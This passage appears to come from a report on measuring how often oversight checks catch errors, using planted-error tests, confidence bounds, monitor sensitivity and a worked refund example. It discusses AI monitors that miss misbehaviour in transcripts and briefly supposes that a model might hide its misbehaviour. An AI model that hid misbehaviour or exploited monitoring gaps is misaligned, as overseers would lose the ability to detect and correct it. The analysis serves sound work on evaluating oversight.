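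The number of reports still matters for misbehaviour that employees can notice. If there were five reports and the monitor flagged all five cases, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate for such cases would be 55%. With 50 reports, all flagged, it would be 94%. To learn about misbehaviour that employees can't notice, OpenAI would have to compare the monitor's alerts with a random sample of sessions, chosen independently of the monitor.

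### Planted errors

If a check acts on all n errors in a seeded test, the 95% lower bound on its activation rate is

0.05^(1/n)

When a check catches every planted error, the 95% lower confidence bound on its catch rate is the rate at which a perfect score would still occur 5% of the time. For 20 planted errors, this bound is about 86%. If the check misses one of the 20, the bound falls to 78%. Showing a catch rate of at least 95% takes 59 catches without a miss, and showing 99% takes 299. The planted errors also have to be independent trials, since 20 copies of the same error may provide little more information than one.

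The bound applies only to errors like those planted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. His first errors were so basic that the models found nearly all. With subtler errors, the best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors at several levels of severity, and almost every system caught more of the blatant ones. Three of the stronger systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors.

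A tester can therefore get almost any detection rate by choosing which errors to plant. It helps to report the rate for each kind of error and weight it by how common that kind is. A check that catches all the obvious errors and 40% of the subtle ones has an overall rate of 70% if the two kinds are equally common, but 46% if nine in ten errors are subtle. The weights have to come from a random sample of real cases. Litvak didn't know how often his kinds of error occur in real papers, so his 71% doesn't show what share of real errors the best system would find.

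People who recognise a test may work more carefully than usual. In a 1977 study, forensic laboratories missed more findings and reported more false ones when they did not know that a sample was a test. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston crime laboratory disguises its tests. A separate quality division invents suspects, fills in police forms and delivers the samples to the police property room like any other evidence. For fingerprint tests, staff registered their own prints in the local database under false names. Between 2015 and 2018 the division submitted 973 samples, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

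The tester should plant the error early enough for the test to cover the steps most likely to fail, such as getting a suspicious case to a reviewer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested the whole process by applying for subsidised health insurance in the names of invented people. According to Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025), all four applicants for 2024 obtained cover, as did 18 of 20 for 2025, so the checks stopped at most two of 24. GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025) cautions that the results do not generalise to everyone enrolled. The results show that the checks were weak against these applications, but real fraudsters may use other methods, and the test does not estimate how many there are.

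### When a check finds nothing

If an event does not occur in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3 ÷ n. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For example, if a monitor raises no alerts in 10 million transcripts, the 95% upper bound on its alert rate is about 3 in 10 million. The exact bound is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence and 0.01 for 99%.

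The rate of misbehaviour could be far higher, because it depends on the monitor's sensitivity s:

misbehaviour rate ≤ 3 ÷ (n × s)

With a sensitivity of 50%, the bound is 6 in 10 million. With 1%, it is 300 in 10 million, so these transcripts could contain up to 300 undetected cases. If the sensitivity is unknown, the absence of alerts sets no upper limit. Reviewers of drug trials face the same problem when a trial reports no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied.

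The agent that takes food orders had a monitor of this kind. According to Zhang and colleagues, its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, an AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125. But nobody had connected its notes to the gate, which could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not answer or broke a fixed rule. The gate's sensitivity to most defects was zero, so its clean record gave no information about them. The batch of 100 deliberately included many difficult conversations, so ordinary customers would probably have met fewer defects.

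Testing the monitor on planted cases can provide the missing estimate of its sensitivity. If it catches all 20, its sensitivity to similar cases is at least 86%, and the bound becomes about 3.5 in 10 million. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%, not 95%.

Veterinary authorities use similar calculations to decide whether a country is free of an animal disease. They first choose a "design prevalence", the lowest infection rate they want to be able to detect. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes scenario trees, which divide the animals into groups with different risks and work out the chance of detecting an infection in each. In the simplest case, with one group and a prevalence p, the chance of at least one detection is

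1 − (1 − p × s)^n

Suppose an AI company wants to detect misbehaviour that occurs once in a million transcripts. If its monitor has a sensitivity of 50%, checking 10 million transcripts gives a 99% chance of at least one alert. With a sensitivity of 10%, the chance is only 63%, so more than a third of the time the monitor would raise no alert despite misbehaviour occurring at that rate.

### Dependence between checks

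How often at least one of two checks catches an error depends on how much their catches overlap, as well as on each check's own rate. If one catches 60% of errors and the other 50%, together they catch 80% when they are independent, 60% when the second finds nothing new, and 100% when the second catches everything the first misses.

Litvak's test shows how much this can matter. Combining all the systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, a large gain from checks that were only partly correlated. But it was still less than independence would predict. GPT-5.5 missed 29 of the 100 errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 40, Gemini 3.1 Pro 58, and the commercial tools Refine.ink and Reviewer3 missed 43 and 70. If these five had made independent mistakes, about two errors would have escaped them all:

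0.29 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.43 × 0.70 ≈ 0.02

Seven errors escaped these five systems and every other system in the test, which together caught 93%. A safety case is concerned with the errors that remain, and assuming independence would put these at two instead of seven, an underestimate by a factor of more than three.

When checks run in sequence, an organisation can avoid assuming that they fail independently by testing the second check only on errors that got past the first. In Anthropic's planted-command test, people refused 13.6% of the commands overall but 5% of those the classifier had missed. If people are the second check, the 5% rate is the one to use.

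### Limited review time

An activation rate measured at one volume may not hold at another. If a team can read 500 flagged cases a day, it covers all of them while there are 500 or fewer, but only a tenth when there are 5,000:

coverage of flagged cases = capacity ÷ number of flagged cases (at most 100%)

The number of flags usually grows with the number of users, but hiring and training reviewers takes time. A safety case written before a product launch can therefore become too optimistic if the product becomes popular.

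False alarms and unsuccessful reviews also take up capacity. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks of American food assistance payments. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, that 80% of flags are real, and that staff correct 80% of the real ones. For every 100 detectable errors, staff would review 100 flags, 80 of them real, and correct 64 errors. In the simulation, the same number of jurisdictions would reach the target if the AI flagged every detectable error as if staff corrected every real flag. Neither improvement would catch errors the AI cannot detect.

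Reviewers can also spend less time on each case instead of skipping some. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts with a planted wrong figure and limited how many figures it could look up. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. With 900 lookups a day, it could check 100 drafts completely. If 900 drafts arrived, one lookup for each would catch 32% of the errors, while checking 100 drafts completely and ignoring the rest would catch only 11%. Spreading the effort works better here because the reviewer chose its first lookup about twice as well as chance. It might work worse if reviewers had to read a whole case before they could recognise an error.

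### Borrowing rates from human institutions

A new AI service has no record of how often its checks act, so its developer could start from rates in similar human institutions. US insurers reversed about a fifth of wrongful refusals, appeals in Michigan corrected about a tenth of wrong fraud findings, and ward staff in the Australian trial called the emergency team for 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. If the service depends on users to appeal, its developer might reasonably start with a range of 5% to 30%.

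One objection is that AI systems differ too much from these institutions. A monitoring model can read every transcript without getting tired, whereas a nurse can't watch every patient. An AI system may also repeat an error thousands of times, which makes the error easier to discover. On the other hand, a model might hide its misbehaviour, which could make it harder to discover than a mistaken insurance decision.

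Human and AI reviewers may also miss different types of error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors checked patient messages that were drafted by AI and contained planted errors. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether something was wrong or missing. AI judges of clinical notes were much worse at noticing missing information than wrong information. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an average human detection rate would be a poor guide to an AI reviewer's.

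The objection is convincing for steps that software carries out, but much weaker for steps that still depend on people, such as noticing a mistake, deciding to appeal or reading a request before approving it. The testers who approved most of Anthropic's planted commands were supervising an AI agent, but they behaved much like the doctors and nurses in the earlier cases. A developer can borrow rates for these steps if the people affected have similar knowledge, effort and incentives. Once it has its own data, it should use that instead.

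A simple way to do this is to treat the borrowed rate as a few imaginary cases. Suppose a developer starts from 20% and gives this the weight of five cases, one of which triggered the check. If a random sample then finds 40 real errors, 12 of which triggered it, the new estimate is

(1 + 12) ÷ (5 + 40) ≈ 29%

The borrowed rate now hardly matters, since the sample alone gives 30%. If the developer never collects a sample, the estimate remains a guess based on another institution's rate.

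### An example with appeals, audits and human review

Suppose a company's AI decides a million refund claims a year for online shops. A monitoring model flags suspicious decisions for staff to review, customers can appeal refusals, and outside auditors reassess a random sample of 2,000 decisions.

The auditors confirm 40 errors, or 2.0%, with a 95% interval from 1.5% to 2.7%. Tests on known cases suggest that they recognise between 80% and 100% of errors, and they check their findings carefully enough to make false alarms negligible. Dividing the confirmed rate by the share they recognise gives an error rate between 1.5% and 3.4%, or 15,000 to 34,000 errors a year, with a middle estimate of 22,000.

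In seeded tests, the monitor catches 40% to 70% of errors, depending on how subtle they are. It raises 30,000 flags a year, but staff have time to read only 15,000, chosen at random. Three-fifths of the errors are wrong refusals. The rest are refunds the AI should not have paid, which no customer will appeal. The company has no data on how many wrongly refused customers appeal, so it borrows the range of 5% to 30%. The low end allows for the possibility that staff have already corrected many of the errors customers would have noticed.

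| | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before any later check | 34,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Monitor flags the error | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Staff have time to read the flag | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Staff correct the error | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Errors left after human review | 29,900 | 17,500 | 10,300 |
| Remaining errors that are wrong refusals | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Customer appeals | 5% | 15% | 30% |
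| Appeal succeeds | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Errors left after appeals | 29,300 | 16,200 | 8,500 |

Between about 8,500 and 29,300 errors remain, and the checks have corrected between 14% and 43% of them. This range is deliberately cautious, because the values are unlikely to be all unfavourable or all favourable at once. If the company had assumed that human review and appeals were independent and each corrected 90% of errors, it would have expected only 220 of the 22,000 to remain.

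The table also helps the company decide what to improve. Under the middle estimate, having enough staff to read every flag would reduce the remaining errors from 16,200 to about 12,000. Doubling the share of wrongly refused customers who appeal would leave 14,900 errors, and deciding every appeal correctly would still leave 15,900. If the number of claims doubled and the company hired nobody, staff could read only a quarter of the flags, and about 36,600 errors would remain.

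The audit directly corrects only the 40 errors it finds. But if ten of those came from the same fault, about a quarter of all 22,000 errors probably did too. Fixing the fault and reopening the affected decisions could then correct up to 5,500 errors, nearly as many as human review and appeals correct together.
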